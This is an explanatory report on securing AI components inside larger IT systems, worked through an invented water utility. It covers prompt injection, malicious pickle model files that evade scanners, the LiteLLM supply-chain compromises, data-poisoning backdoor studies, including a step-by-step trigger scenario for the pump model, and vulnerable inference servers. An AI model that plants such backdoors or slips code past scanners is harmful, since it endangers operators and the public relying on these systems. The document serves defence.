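# Security requirements for AI components in larger IT systems

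## AI components as parts of larger IT systems

An AI component is a trained model together with the data, code and interfaces it needs to work inside a larger IT system. Companies rarely run a model by itself. A fault detector needs sensor readings and someone to receive its warnings, and a customer-service chatbot needs a web page, a server and usually a database of accounts. The *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (DIN and DKE, 2020) describes AI systems as essentially IT systems, which always need links to other IT components for practical use.

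An attacker can attack the model or anything connected to it. Much of the defence is ordinary IT security, such as passwords, updates, network separation and backups. The rest concerns the model, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

### What an AI component consists of

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program adjusts the weights until the function's outputs fit a set of examples, called the training data. A small fault detector may have a few thousand weights and a large language model hundreds of billions. Developers store the weights in files, which anyone with access can copy or replace. Serving software loads the weights into memory and answers requests, while other code prepares the inputs and converts the outputs into a usable form. Other programs usually connect to these parts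 through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format for requests between programs.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) recommends, but does not require, that producers supply a "software bill of materials" for AI, an inventory of everything that went into a system. The inventory covers each model, each dataset and its origin, the underlying software and hardware, and the data flows between the parts, including flows to outside services. The entry for a model includes a hash, a short code computed from the model file, and the hash changes if anyone alters the file. These entries supplement the inventory for conventional software, because AI systems are also software systems.

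The following sections discuss three types of AI component. A predictive model turns input data into a score, class or forecast, such as the probability that a pump will fail within two weeks. Its inputs usually have a fixed format, and its output can take only a few forms. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and generates a likely continuation, one token at a time. Its input and output can be almost any text.

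An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with software that carries out its chosen actions. The model generates a tool call, a structured request such as "look up account 4417". The software executes the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then continues, perhaps with another tool call. The model can access the database only through this software, which is important for security because the software can refuse a request.

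A wrong score from a predictive model does harm only when a person or program acts on it, whereas an agent's mistake may itself be an action. An inventory entry for how much an AI system decides on its own would help in judging the damage from a break-in. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered adding one but left it out for now. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* describes plans by NIST, the US standards institute, for separate sets of security controls for language-model assistants, predictive models, single agents and groups of agents. Security controls are technical or organisational measures that prevent, detect or limit attacks. The title uses "Super Intelligence" only because an executive order of September 2026 told US agencies to write "SI" where they had written "AI".

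### The basic security terms

Security engineers describe what they protect in terms of three properties, and NIST builds its planned AI controls around the same three. Confidentiality means that only authorised people and programs can read information. Integrity means that nobody can alter information, or the working of a system, without authorisation. Availability means that the system works when people need it. A thief who copies a weights file breaches confidentiality, someone who tampers with a sensor reading breaches integrity, and a flood of requests that stalls the server reduces availability. The importance of each property depends on the system. For pump vibration data, integrity matters more than confidentiality, because false data could leave a district without water and a leak would do little harm.

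A system's attack surface is every point where an attacker can put something in or get something out. In a draft outline of controls for predictive AI, NIST (2026) notes that this surface can differ from that of traditional business IT, and advises organisations to adapt their existing scanning tools to machine-learning frameworks, fast-changing specialist libraries and model files.

A trust boundary is a line in a system where data or requests pass between parts that deserve different degrees of trust. An email from a stranger crosses one when it reaches a company's mail server. The receiving side has to check what arrives, because the sender may be lying or may have lost control of their computer. Much of security design consists of finding these boundaries and deciding which check belongs at each.

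Least privilege is the rule that each part of a system gets only the access its task needs. NIST applies it to services, AI agents and the automated pipelines that train models, as well as to people. It suggests giving each of these its own identity so that, for example, a training job can open only its dataset. Least privilege limits an intruder to what the compromised part was able to do, though it does not prevent the break-in itself.

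Some risk, called residual risk, remains whatever controls are applied. AI systems tend to have more of it, as ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, warns.

### The worked example: a water company

The company in this example is invented. It supplies a mid-sized city, runs 400 pumps and has two AI components. That is a realistic picture of the sector. According to WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Release Joint Guidance*, utilities increasingly evaluate or adopt AI tools for operations, monitoring and administration. (WaterISAC is the water sector's body for sharing security information.)

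One component is a model that predicts pump failures. Sensors on each pump measure vibration, temperature, pressure and motor current. Once a minute, a small computer at the pumping station sends the readings to a server at headquarters, where the model computes a score between 0 and 1 for each pump. If a score is above 0.8, the maintenance software opens a work order and an engineer inspects the pump. Engineers and outside contractors record what they find, and every three months the company retrains the model on those records. The model cannot start or stop a pump. The pumps, their sensors and their controllers are operational technology (OT), the term for computers that monitor or control physical equipment. One of NIST's two test cases for predictive AI is nearly the same, including the automatic work orders and the updates from actual repairs.

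The other component is a language-model assistant for customer email. When a message arrives, the assistant's software combines it with the company's standing instructions into one text and sends that text to a language model run by an outside provider. The model generates a tool call requesting the customer's account record. Software at the company queries the database and returns the record, and the model drafts a reply. An employee reads, corrects and sends the draft. The assistant is an AI agent by the definition above, but it has only one tool and cannot send email or change an account.

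The table lists the points where data crosses a trust boundary in the two systems. The last column gives the property that an attacker at that point threatens most directly.

| Entry point | What crosses | Trust boundary | Main property at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pump model** | | | |
| Sensor readings | Vibration, temperature, pressure, motor current | Unstaffed pumping stations → headquarters | Integrity |
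| Repair records | Findings that later serve as training data | Engineers and contractors → training pipeline | Integrity |
| Model files and packages | Weights, software libraries | Outside suppliers → company server | Integrity |
| Scores | Failure warnings | Pump model → maintenance software | Integrity, availability |
| **Email assistant** | | | |
| Customer email | Free text and attachments | Anyone with an email address → assistant | Integrity, confidentiality |
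| Model requests | Instructions, email and account data | Company → model provider | Confidentiality, availability |
| Account lookups | Tool calls one way, records the other | Assistant ↔ customer database | Confidentiality |
| Draft replies | Text that may contain account data | Assistant → employee → customer | Confidentiality, integrity |

Customer email is the most exposed flow in the table, since an attacker can use it just by sending a message. The account lookup is less safe than it looks because, although the company owns the database, some fields hold text that customers typed into a web form, such as directions for finding the meter. That text should be trusted no more than an email. The table omits flows that cross no boundary. For example, the program that averages the sensor readings runs on the same server as the pump model, under the same administrators, so an intruder who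 controlled one would control both.

### What a usable security requirement contains

Once the boundaries are marked, the company can write security requirements for each one. A usable security requirement specifies an asset (what to protect), a threat (who or what could harm it, and by which route), a measure, and the evidence that the measure works. Without the evidence, a supplier and a customer have no way to settle a disagreement about whether the product complies.

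The ETSI standard contains a good specimen of the vague kind. Developers and operators shall ensure that their AI systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". Nobody could object to that, and nobody could test it as it stands. In fairness, the standard has to suit every organisation from a hospital to a bank, and ETSI publishes separate guidance on assessing conformity. A newer specification from ETSI, TS 104 008, describes how to turn high-level requirements into assessment criteria and collect evidence for them continuously. But somebody still has to fill in the particulars. For the pump model, part of the clause might become:

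- *Asset:* the integrity of the failure scores for all 400 pumps.
- *Threat:* an intruder at a pumping station, or a defective device there, causes readings to go missing, freeze or take physically impossible values.
- *Measure:* a program in front of the model checks each reading against the limits for that sensor. If a reading breaks the limits, repeats exactly for five minutes or fails to arrive for five minutes, the program withholds the score, marks the pump "not monitored" and alerts the maintenance desk.
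- *Evidence:* before each release and after each retraining, a tester replays 200 recorded faults of these kinds. The release passes only if every one of them produces the mark and the alert within six minutes. The company keeps the log.

This version is longer and covers less. An intruder who sends false but plausible readings would pass all its checks, a gap that the original wording hid. The "adversarial attacks" in ETSI's sentence therefore need a separate requirement, probably with weaker evidence behind it.

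Under another, more specific ETSI provision, an AI system that interacts with other systems may hold only the permissions on them that its function requires. The water company can give the assistant a database login that can read accounts but not change them, and a tester can confirm this by trying to change one. The database will refuse the change regardless of what text the language model generates. Evidence this strong is available for the conventional software around a model, but it is much harder to get for the model itself because of how AI components differ from ordinary software.

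### Three differences from ordinary software

**Learned behaviour without a complete specification.** A programmer who writes "raise an alarm above 90 degrees" leaves a rule that a colleague can read, check and correct. The pump model instead uses weights that training fitted to past failures, and no document specifies the right score for every combination of vibration, temperature, pressure and current. Testers can therefore compare the model only with examples, and if it gives a wrong score, they will find no faulty line of code to repair. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) says that AI's behaviour and vulnerabilities tend to be more dependent on context, more opaque and harder to predict than those of other computer systems. It adds that some vulnerabilities are difficult to remove because they are inherent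 in the model or its training data. This text is a preliminary draft, and NIST is still reviewing the public comments on it, according to NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*.

**Instructions and data in one channel.** A well-written database program sends commands separately from values, so a command entered as a customer's name is treated only as a name. A language model has no such separation and receives the company's standing instructions, the customer's email and the account record as one sequence of tokens. The ETSI standard's definition of a prompt likewise covers questions, instructions and context. Developers mark which part came from whom and train models to give the operator's part priority, but this priority is learned behaviour that no mechanism enforces. This makes prompt injection possible, in which a language model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction from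 its operator. For predictive models, NIST recommends screening inputs for hidden commands, much as web developers screen for malicious database queries. This is feasible for sensor readings, which should contain only numbers, but harder for a customer's email, which is free text and full of legitimate requests.

**Statistical outputs that change with retraining.** Even a good predictive model is sometimes wrong. Suppose two of the water company's 400 pumps are about to fail in a typical week, and the model catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm for 1% of healthy pumps. The engineers then receive about two real alarms and four false ones a week, and they miss a failure roughly every five weeks. If an attacker suppresses a single warning, the result looks just like one of these ordinary misses. Language model outputs also vary randomly, because the serving software usually draws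 each token from a probability distribution, so the same email can yield two different drafts.

Test results for such a component are statistical too. If the assistant handles 300 randomly chosen emails without an error, the company can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate on similar emails is below about 1%. But an attacker does not choose emails at random and will keep trying until one causes an error.

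Test results also go out of date. After retraining, sensor readings that used to give a pump a score of 0.85 may give it 0.7, so no work order opens, even though the code has not changed. NIST cautions that even minor configuration changes could significantly alter a predictive model's behaviour. ETSI recommends treating a major update as a new version of the model and repeating the security tests. The company retrains the pump model itself and so controls when it changes, but the assistant's outside provider may replace its model on its own schedule. ETSI advises developers to offer previews and versioned interfaces so that customers can test a new model before they depend on it. Without a fixed version, the company's test results from March may not apply to the model that answers its email in April.

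## Models, training data and software packages from outside

Few organisations build an AI component from scratch. The water company's pump model runs on free software packages that strangers publish online. Suppose its developers also started from a vibration model that an outside supplier had pretrained on thousands of other machines, then fine-tuned it (continued its training) on the company's own repair records, many of which contractors wrote. The packages, the model's weights and the data would then all come at least partly from people the company does not employ. An attacker who tampers with any of these can compromise the component before the company switches it on, which is known as a supply-chain attack.

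### Model files that run code

A file of model weights saved in the pickle format can contain more than numbers, so it may not be harmless. Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving objects from memory to a file, and the machine-learning library PyTorch uses it to store models. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) calls it the most popular format for pretrained models. Rebuilding the objects from the file is called deserialisation.

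A pickle file contains a sequence of instructions that an interpreter in Python executes. Most of them build data, for example by creating a table or putting a number in it. But the instruction GLOBAL fetches a function by name from the Python libraries on the computer, and REDUCE calls that function with values from the file. The format has these instructions because Python can rebuild some objects only by calling a function. An attacker can use them to call a function that runs operating-system commands and supply the command in the file. The command runs while the file loads, before the model is used, and has every permission of the program that loaded the file. The model may still work normally afterwards, so the attack may go unnoticed.

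The safetensors format prevents a weights file from running code when it is loaded. The file begins with a header that lists the name, shape, number type and position of each block of weights, followed by the weights themselves, which the loader copies into memory. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so a correctly written loader has nothing to execute. However, running the model also requires code that defines its layers, and some publishers supply their own Python code for this. A company that insists on safetensors but runs the publisher's code is therefore still exposed to any malicious code it contains.

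PyTorch's "weights-only" mode, now the default, is a weaker protection with a confusingly similar name. It still reads pickle files but lets them call only functions on an approved list. Pradhan and colleagues bypassed it by replacing an approved Python module with their own code under the same name. The loader ran the code because the name matched one on its list.

Scanners have the same weakness. Model hubs, websites where anyone can publish a model, use them to check uploads. Most of these scanners take a pickle file apart without running it and compare the functions it fetches with a list of forbidden or permitted ones. A list of forbidden functions is never complete, because more than a hundred packages in Python's public package store contain functions that can run code. Other scanners load the file in an isolated environment and watch what it does. This is slower, and malicious code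 can stay inactive during the scan. One sample in *ShadowPickle* does nothing if it detects a virtual machine, where a scanner would normally run it. Across ten scanners, the attack with the replaced module escaped detection 63% of the time.

Malicious files on the hubs appear to be rare, though the reported rates differ widely between scans. Pradhan and colleagues cite a scan of about 760,000 models on Hugging Face, the best-known hub, in which a detector called MalHug found 91 malicious ones, or about one in 8,400. Another detector, ModelTracer, found 14 among 12,793 models, or about one in 900. Because the scans used different detectors and samples, the gap does not show whether the problem grew or shrank. Both figures also exclude any malicious models the detectors missed. Hugging Face has over 2.5 million models, so even the lower rate would mean about 300 malicious ones. A company that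 picks a well-known supplier is less likely to get a malicious model than one that downloads whatever ranks first in a search, but refusing pickle files takes little effort and reduces the risk for both.

### The LiteLLM compromise of October 2026

Packages give attackers a more direct route than model files, because packages are code and users expect them to run. LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program call language models from many providers in one format. The water company's email assistant could well use it. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post by Mozilla.ai, reports over 95 million downloads a month. Twice in 2026, attackers got malicious versions of LiteLLM into PyPI, the public package store.

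*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the October attack to May 27, when someone at LiteLLM published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal tool. Colleagues quickly noticed and removed the file, but nobody revoked the key. On October 10 an attacker used it to enter the tool and found an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's entire account on GitHub, where the company keeps its source code. The attacker then used that token to steal the tokens of two engineers.

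Publishing a release normally required approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the office. The week of the attack, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to ship fixes faster, so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker pointed the release system at a malicious repository, started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with another's. Jensen and Wang add that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway, but this would have left more traces in the logs.

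A malicious release of LiteLLM, version 1.107.0, reached PyPI at about 11:40 UTC on October 21. LiteLLM noticed shortly before 13:00 and had the release frozen by 13:23. Users downloaded it about 49,000 times before then, according to figures from the security company Wiz that Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. The malware collected passwords and access keys, and within four and a half hours of the upload the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen cloud accounts could reach. The download count is not a count of victims, because automated systems often fetch the same package many times, and as of October 26 no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. Martin also cites Microsoft as saying that the malware ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even for a program that never used LiteLLM. If the water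 company ran its assistant and its pump model on the same server, installing this release only for the assistant would have exposed the pump model too.

In the March attack, by contrast, the attackers appear to have stolen publishing credentials through Trivy, a security scanner that ran in LiteLLM's release process, and then uploaded two versions of LiteLLM straight to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that the packages were available for about 40 minutes, but NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* says that they were quarantined three hours after the upload. Users of LiteLLM's official server image were not affected because its build instructions pin every package, which means they name an exact version instead of accepting the newest. Projects that had never chosen LiteLLM were also at risk if they received it because another package depended on it.

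Pinning, plus a rule to wait a week or two before adopting a new release, would have protected a company from both attacks, since each ended within hours. The rule also delays security fixes, so it needs an exception for urgent ones. It relies on other people installing the release early and noticing problems, so it would fail against malware that went unnoticed for a month.

### Poisoned data and backdoors

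Data poisoning means putting malicious examples into training data to change what a model learns. Its most awkward form is the backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen. In the pump model, it could work as follows:

1. The attacker gets access to the training data, say through a contractor's login for the repair records, and to the readings from a few pumping stations.
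2. The attacker picks a trigger that rarely occurs by itself. A pressure at the very top of its normal range together with a motor current at the very bottom would do, since each reading alone passes the range check.
3. For some pumps with worn bearings, the attacker produces this combination in the readings and enters "no fault found" in the records.
4. At the next retraining, the program adjusts the weights to fit all the records. Wear cannot explain why these pumps count as healthy, whereas the trigger can, so the model learns to give a low score when it sees the trigger.
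5. Engineers test the new model on ordinary records. The trigger is absent from them, and the model passes.
6. Months later the attacker produces the trigger at a pump that is about to fail. The score stays below 0.8 and no work order opens.

A dishonest contractor could do damage with less effort by recording "no fault found" for every worn pump of one make, until the model learned that this make hardly ever fails. This attack needs no trigger and no access to the stations, though a test on that make of pump might reveal it. With about two failures a week, the company gains only some 26 examples of failing pumps per quarter, so five false entries would corrupt nearly a fifth of them.

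Earlier studies of poisoning in large language models assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model is an enormous amount of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested whether an attacker needs more poisoned documents as the training data grows. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Larger models received proportionally more text, from 6 to 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each of these documents opened with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens, so that a successfully poisoned model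 would produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, several hundred times less than the 0.1% in the earlier studies. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples again made little difference. Fine-tuning is closer to what an ordinary company does, and the data for it often comes from outside contractors.

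The study tested models of up to 13 billion weights, and leading models are larger. Gibberish is also an easy behaviour to teach and of modest use to an attacker. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted during the initial training survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. The figure of 250 also does not carry over to the pump model, which is millions of times smaller. The study still gives defenders reason to count the poisoned examples an attacker could insert, because even a tiny percentage of the training data can be enough to plant a backdoor.

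Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small image classifier to recognise handwritten digits, which is the closest case in this research to the pump model. They then fine-tuned it on data that included 500 poisoned images of digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the false label 7. When they tested the patch on the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, which had never carried it in training, the classifier labelled 9.8% of them as 7. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, the rate rose to 60.5%, while the classifier almost never mistook digits without the patch for a 7.

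The proposed explanation is that the poisoned images alone leave the cause of the label ambiguous. The patch always occurs together with the shapes of the digits 0 to 4, so the label 7 could belong to either. The clean images show the same shapes with other labels, so only the patch can account for the 7. Adding the same number of clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 did not have this effect and lowered the rate to 6.2%.

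The poisoned images were already harmful without the clean data, however, since the patch worked almost every time on the digits 0 to 4 either way. The clean data only spread the backdoor to new digits. It made a larger difference in the language-model experiments, where the planted behaviour was to answer in German when a certain name appeared. A model fine-tuned on 5,000 poisoned lists of numbers never did this, while one trained on the same lists plus 100,000 clean ones did it 72% of the time. Clarke and colleagues used small models and created the poisoned data themselves. The effect also depended on clean data that closely resembled the poisoned data, but a company's own records often do resemble those of its contractors.

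The water company should therefore not judge a contractor's records by training a trial model on them alone. Instead, it can train one model on all its records and another on all except that contractor's, then compare their scores for the pumps the contractor inspected, since any trigger must be in the records of those pumps. If the second model gives high scores to a batch of pumps that the contractor called healthy, an engineer should inspect them. The company can also check entries against invoices for spare parts, and store the author of each record so that it can retrain without a suspect author's records. It cannot do any of this for the pretrained vibration model, because it has never seen that model's training data.

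### Hashes, signatures and inventories

The company can check where the vibration model came from. The simplest tool is the hash, a short code that changes whenever the file does. If the file's current hash matches the one the company recorded when it tested the model, the file has not changed since then. A hash published on the same web page as the download is much less reliable, because an attacker who can replace the file can usually replace the hash too.

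A publisher computes a digital signature from a file's hash with a private key, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key. Large models often consist of many files, so one signature can cover a list of their hashes. A valid signature is commonly said to prove who supplied a file and that nobody has changed it since.

Strictly speaking, a signature proves only that whoever controlled the supplier's signing process released exactly this file. LiteLLM's two incidents illustrate this. In March the attackers bypassed the official release process, so their packages would have lacked a signature that only this process could produce. LiteLLM started signing its server images after that attack. In October, by LiteLLM's own account, its pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. The signature correctly showed that the release came from LiteLLM's pipeline, but an attacker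 was operating that pipeline. In November LiteLLM switched to "keyless" signing, in which the release process gets a short-lived certificate for each signature, so there is no permanent key to steal. That is an improvement, but the October attacker controlled the process itself and would presumably have obtained a valid certificate too.

Even when the supplier signed the model, the signature can only be used to check the file's bytes, not the model's behavior. An honest supplier who unknowingly produces a backdoored model by training on poisoned data will still sign it.

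Inventories record what is installed. On October 21, every user of Python packages needed to know whether LiteLLM 1.107.0 was anywhere in their systems, including as a dependency of other software. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* defines a software bill of materials as a nested inventory, which also lists the components of each component. Two machine-readable formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, are widely used, so a program can search thousands of inventories for one version number. Both formats also have fields for models and datasets.

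Government guidance on what software and AI inventories should contain is recent. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the US cybersecurity agency published with partner agencies on July 29, replaces a US list from 2021. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's voluntary list for AI inventories dates from May 2026. It could help companies meet some duties under the EU AI Act, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' briefing *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). For data poisoning, the most useful entry is the origin of each dataset. If a data supplier turns out to be compromised, the company can find every model trained on that supplier's data, although the inventory will not show that some of the records are false.

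### Accepting an outside model for the pumps

The table applies these checks to four things that could be wrong with the vibration model.

| Problem | Is the signature valid? | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone replaced the file on the download site | No | Signature check |
| An attacker in the supplier's release process put code into the model file | Yes | Refusing every format that can run code |
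| The supplier trained on poisoned data | Yes | Tests, but only if they happen to include the trigger |
| The supplier's machines behave differently from the company's pumps | Yes | Tests on the company's own past failures |

Refusing unsafe formats and unknown files is easy to turn into a requirement with firm evidence behind it:

- *Asset:* the server at headquarters that runs the pump model.
- *Threat:* a model file or package from outside contains malicious code, or differs from the version the company tested.
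- *Measure:* the server loads only safetensors files whose hashes are on an approved list, together with model code that the company has reviewed. It installs packages only from an internal store, at pinned versions and no sooner than 14 days after release. Two named employees can approve an urgent security fix earlier.
- *Evidence:* before each release, a tester tries to load a pickle file, a safetensors file with one altered byte and a package version that is not on the list. The server must refuse all three.

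The last two rows of the table concern the model's behaviour, which this requirement does not cover. Running the model on data from the company's past failures will show fairly well whether it suits the company's pumps. This test will probably not expose a backdoor, because the tester does not know the trigger and cannot try every combination of readings. The company can make a backdoor less useful to an attacker by having an ordinary program open a work order whenever vibration exceeds the manufacturer's limit, whatever score the model gives. This rule would miss the early signs of wear that the company bought the model to detect, but a backdoor in the model's weights could not switch it off.

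## The servers and interfaces that run a model

A model file needs a program to load it and answer requests. That program and the ones around it are conventional software, and attackers mostly get in through flaws common to such software. The water company's pump model needs only one server at headquarters. A request from the email assistant passes through more software, some at the company and some at the provider that runs the language model.

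### One request from gateway to reply

Suppose a customer emails to ask why a bill has doubled. The assistant's software adds the company's standing instructions to the email and sends both to a gateway. This server checks which program is calling, attaches the company's secret key for the provider and forwards the request. At the provider, an inference server splits the text into tokens and schedules the work. An accelerator, usually a graphics processor (GPU), does the arithmetic, and a cache stores intermediate results so that the accelerator does not recompute them for each new token. The reply then returns through the gateway.

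| Step | Ordinary flaw | Conventional control |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Attackers skip the login or slip commands into a request | A login on every interface, prompt updates, no access from the internet |
| Inference server | It accepts messages from anyone and runs code hidden in them | Logins between machines, message formats that hold only data |
| Accelerator | A request makes the software write outside its own memory | Size checks, updates, a closed network between the machines |
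| Cache | One customer's data reaches another | Separate caches for separate customers |
| Reply | An error message reveals internal details | A generic error message, with the details only in the server's log |

A gateway is convenient because developers store each provider's key in it once. Applications use substitute keys with their own rate limits and budgets, as the security company Brandefense describes. But whoever controls the gateway controls all the real keys. LiteLLM, the package from the October supply-chain attack, can also run as a gateway, and in 2026 attackers broke into LiteLLM gateways without tampering with the package. Two functions for previewing a tool server let any logged-in user run commands on the gateway's machine, according to PointGuard AI's *LiteLLM Command Injection Enables Remote Code Execution (CVE-2026-42271)*. A second flaw, in the web framework Starlette,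 let attackers skip the login. CISA added the first flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on June 8. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attackers who stole credentials from LiteLLM gateways and mined cryptocurrency on them. LiteLLM version 1.83.7 fixes both flaws, according to the security company Aviatrix.

LiteLLM also had an SQL injection flaw, which Miggo's *RCE in LiteLLM* covers. In an SQL injection, the database runs text as a command when it should treat it as a value. Web developers have known how to prevent this for over twenty years.

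### Servers that trust their network

Developers of AI serving software often assume that only trusted machines can reach it and leave the operator to ensure this. *InferD* (2026), a paper on decoy AI servers, gives Ray as an example. Ray spreads computing jobs over many machines, and its developers deliberately left the login off its dashboard because they expected a firewall around the cluster. In the ShadowRay campaign, which became public in 2024, attackers found clusters without that firewall and ran cryptocurrency miners on them. Ray is designed to run code that users submit, so the attackers did not need to exploit a programming error.

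ShadowMQ was a programming error that spread as developers copied whole files between projects. In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security examined Llama Stack, Meta's software for running its language models. Its processes exchanged messages through the ZeroMQ library and unpacked them with pickle, a Python format that can run code while it loads. The connection required no login, so anyone who could reach it could run commands on the server with one message. In *ShadowMQ*, Oligo Security reports nearly identical code in Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and two popular open-source inference servers, vLLM and SGLang. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM".

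Meta and Modular replaced pickle with formats that hold only data. Nvidia added a check that rejects messages from senders without a secret key, and vLLM made a newer, safe engine its default. When The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) reported the findings that November, SGLang's fix was still incomplete and Microsoft's research server Sarathi-Serve had no fix.

The problem persisted after it was publicized. LMCache, which speeds up servers such as vLLM by managing their caches, had contained the same combination of ZeroMQ, pickle and no login since October 2025. The security company JFrog disclosed the flaw a year later, according to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026). By default, LMCache's server accepts connections only from its own machine, so outsiders cannot exploit the flaw. But the project's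 example for clusters made the server accept connections from any network, and operators tend to copy examples. No fix was available on the day of the disclosure. Version 0.5.6, available by October 16, replaced pickle with a data-only format, according to OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026).

Memory errors are another old problem. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in the engine llama.cpp, which has an optional server that spreads a model's arithmetic across several computers. The server checks that a copied block of numbers fits its destination, but it skipped the check when a request gave a destination with zero elements. An attacker without a login could then overwrite other memory and crash the server or run code on it. The developers released a fix, build b12658, on November 24, two days before the disclosure.

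Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own computer, had the opposite error and read memory it should not have. With three requests, an outsider could obtain keys and other users' conversations. Version 0.17.1 fixed this on February 25, 2026, about ten weeks before the disclosure reported in *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026), so operators who updated promptly were safe when the details became public.

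The error message from a failed request can help an attacker. Operating systems load programs at random memory addresses so that attackers cannot predict them. When someone sent vLLM an invalid image, its error message included one of these addresses, which cut the number of guesses an attacker needed from four billion to about eight. An attacker could then use this address and a flaw in an image decoder to run code on the server. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*, an entry in the US vulnerability database, lists version 0.14.1 as the fix.

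### How many model servers are open to the internet

After installation, Ollama accepts connections only from its own machine. Its interface has no login, so an operator who opens it to the internet gives everyone access. According to *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026), the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 such open servers in a scan on November 10, 2026. Rapid7 then read each server's list of models, which any visitor can do. On 4,209 servers (54.8%), the list contained signs of outsiders, such as models loaded from a bare internet address. The true share may be higher, because a visitor who only used the models already there would leave no such sign.

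Other counts are far larger. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the scanning company Censys, found 175,108 Ollama hosts, but this total covers 293 days, and 36% of the hosts appeared only once. Growth rates are also hard to interpret. In *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, the newsletter author insecurestack repeated a search that had found 1,139 servers in September 2025 and got over 25,000 seven months later, partly because the search engine had become better at recognising Ollama. Censys also reports that exposed AI software of all kinds grew by 63% in nine months, to 267,915 addresses. But 113,926 of these run n8n, a tool for automating workflows, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds*.

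Attackers find an open server quickly. For *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, Lenhard (2026) put online 14 decoys that looked like misconfigured model servers. The first malicious request arrived within five hours, and 11,312 addresses sent requests over four weeks. Only about 6% of those addresses requested output from a model. Most requests only collected information, such as which models and versions a server had.

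None of the attacks in these cases depended on what a model had learned. Requiring logins, closing networks, using data-only formats and installing updates promptly would have stopped nearly all of them, so conventional security applies here almost unchanged. Published cases may lean toward familiar flaws, since researchers find what they know how to look for. Still, these measures would have protected an operator even from the LMCache flaw before a fix existed, because outsiders could not have reached the server. For the pump model, the water company can allow connections only from the machine that collects the readings and from the maintenance software. A tester then tries to connect from an office laptop and from outside the company, and both attempts must fail.

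### Customers who share accelerators and caches

Accelerators are expensive and work most efficiently on many requests at once. Providers therefore often run the water company's requests and another customer's through the same copy of a model on the same accelerator, with only software separating them.

Caches make this separation harder. For each token, every layer of the model produces two lists of numbers, called keys and values, which the layer needs again for all later tokens. In a model with 32 layers and 1,024 numbers per list, at two bytes per number, one token takes 2 × 32 × 1,024 × 2 = 131,072 bytes. The cache for a text of 100,000 tokens then takes about 13 GB, a large part of one accelerator's memory.

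To save computation, many servers keep these results and reuse them when a later request begins with the same tokens. The reply then starts sooner, and another customer can measure the difference. An attacker could use that difference to confirm a guess about how the assistant's requests begin. The guess has to match from the first token, so to confirm an account balance the attacker would also need to know the standing instructions and the customer's whole email, which come before it. This makes the attack laborious, though less so against companies whose requests mostly follow a public template.

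A provider can prevent this by mixing a secret value for each customer into the cache's index, so that one customer's text never matches another's. vLLM calls this value a cache salt. The Hacker News reports that before version 0.30.0, one request with a malformed salt could crash vLLM if it used LMCache's separate cache server. A GitHub user has also alleged that outsiders can read other customers' cached data in LMCache without a login, but the maintainers had not confirmed this at the time of that report.

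Confidential computing reduces how much a customer has to trust the provider. The processor encrypts a program's memory with keys that never leave the chip, so neither the provider's administrators nor an intruder in the host's operating system can read it. Some accelerators support this too. Before sending any data, the customer's software can ask for an attestation, a statement signed by the chip that contains a hash of the loaded software. If the hash is not the expected one, the customer's software sends nothing.

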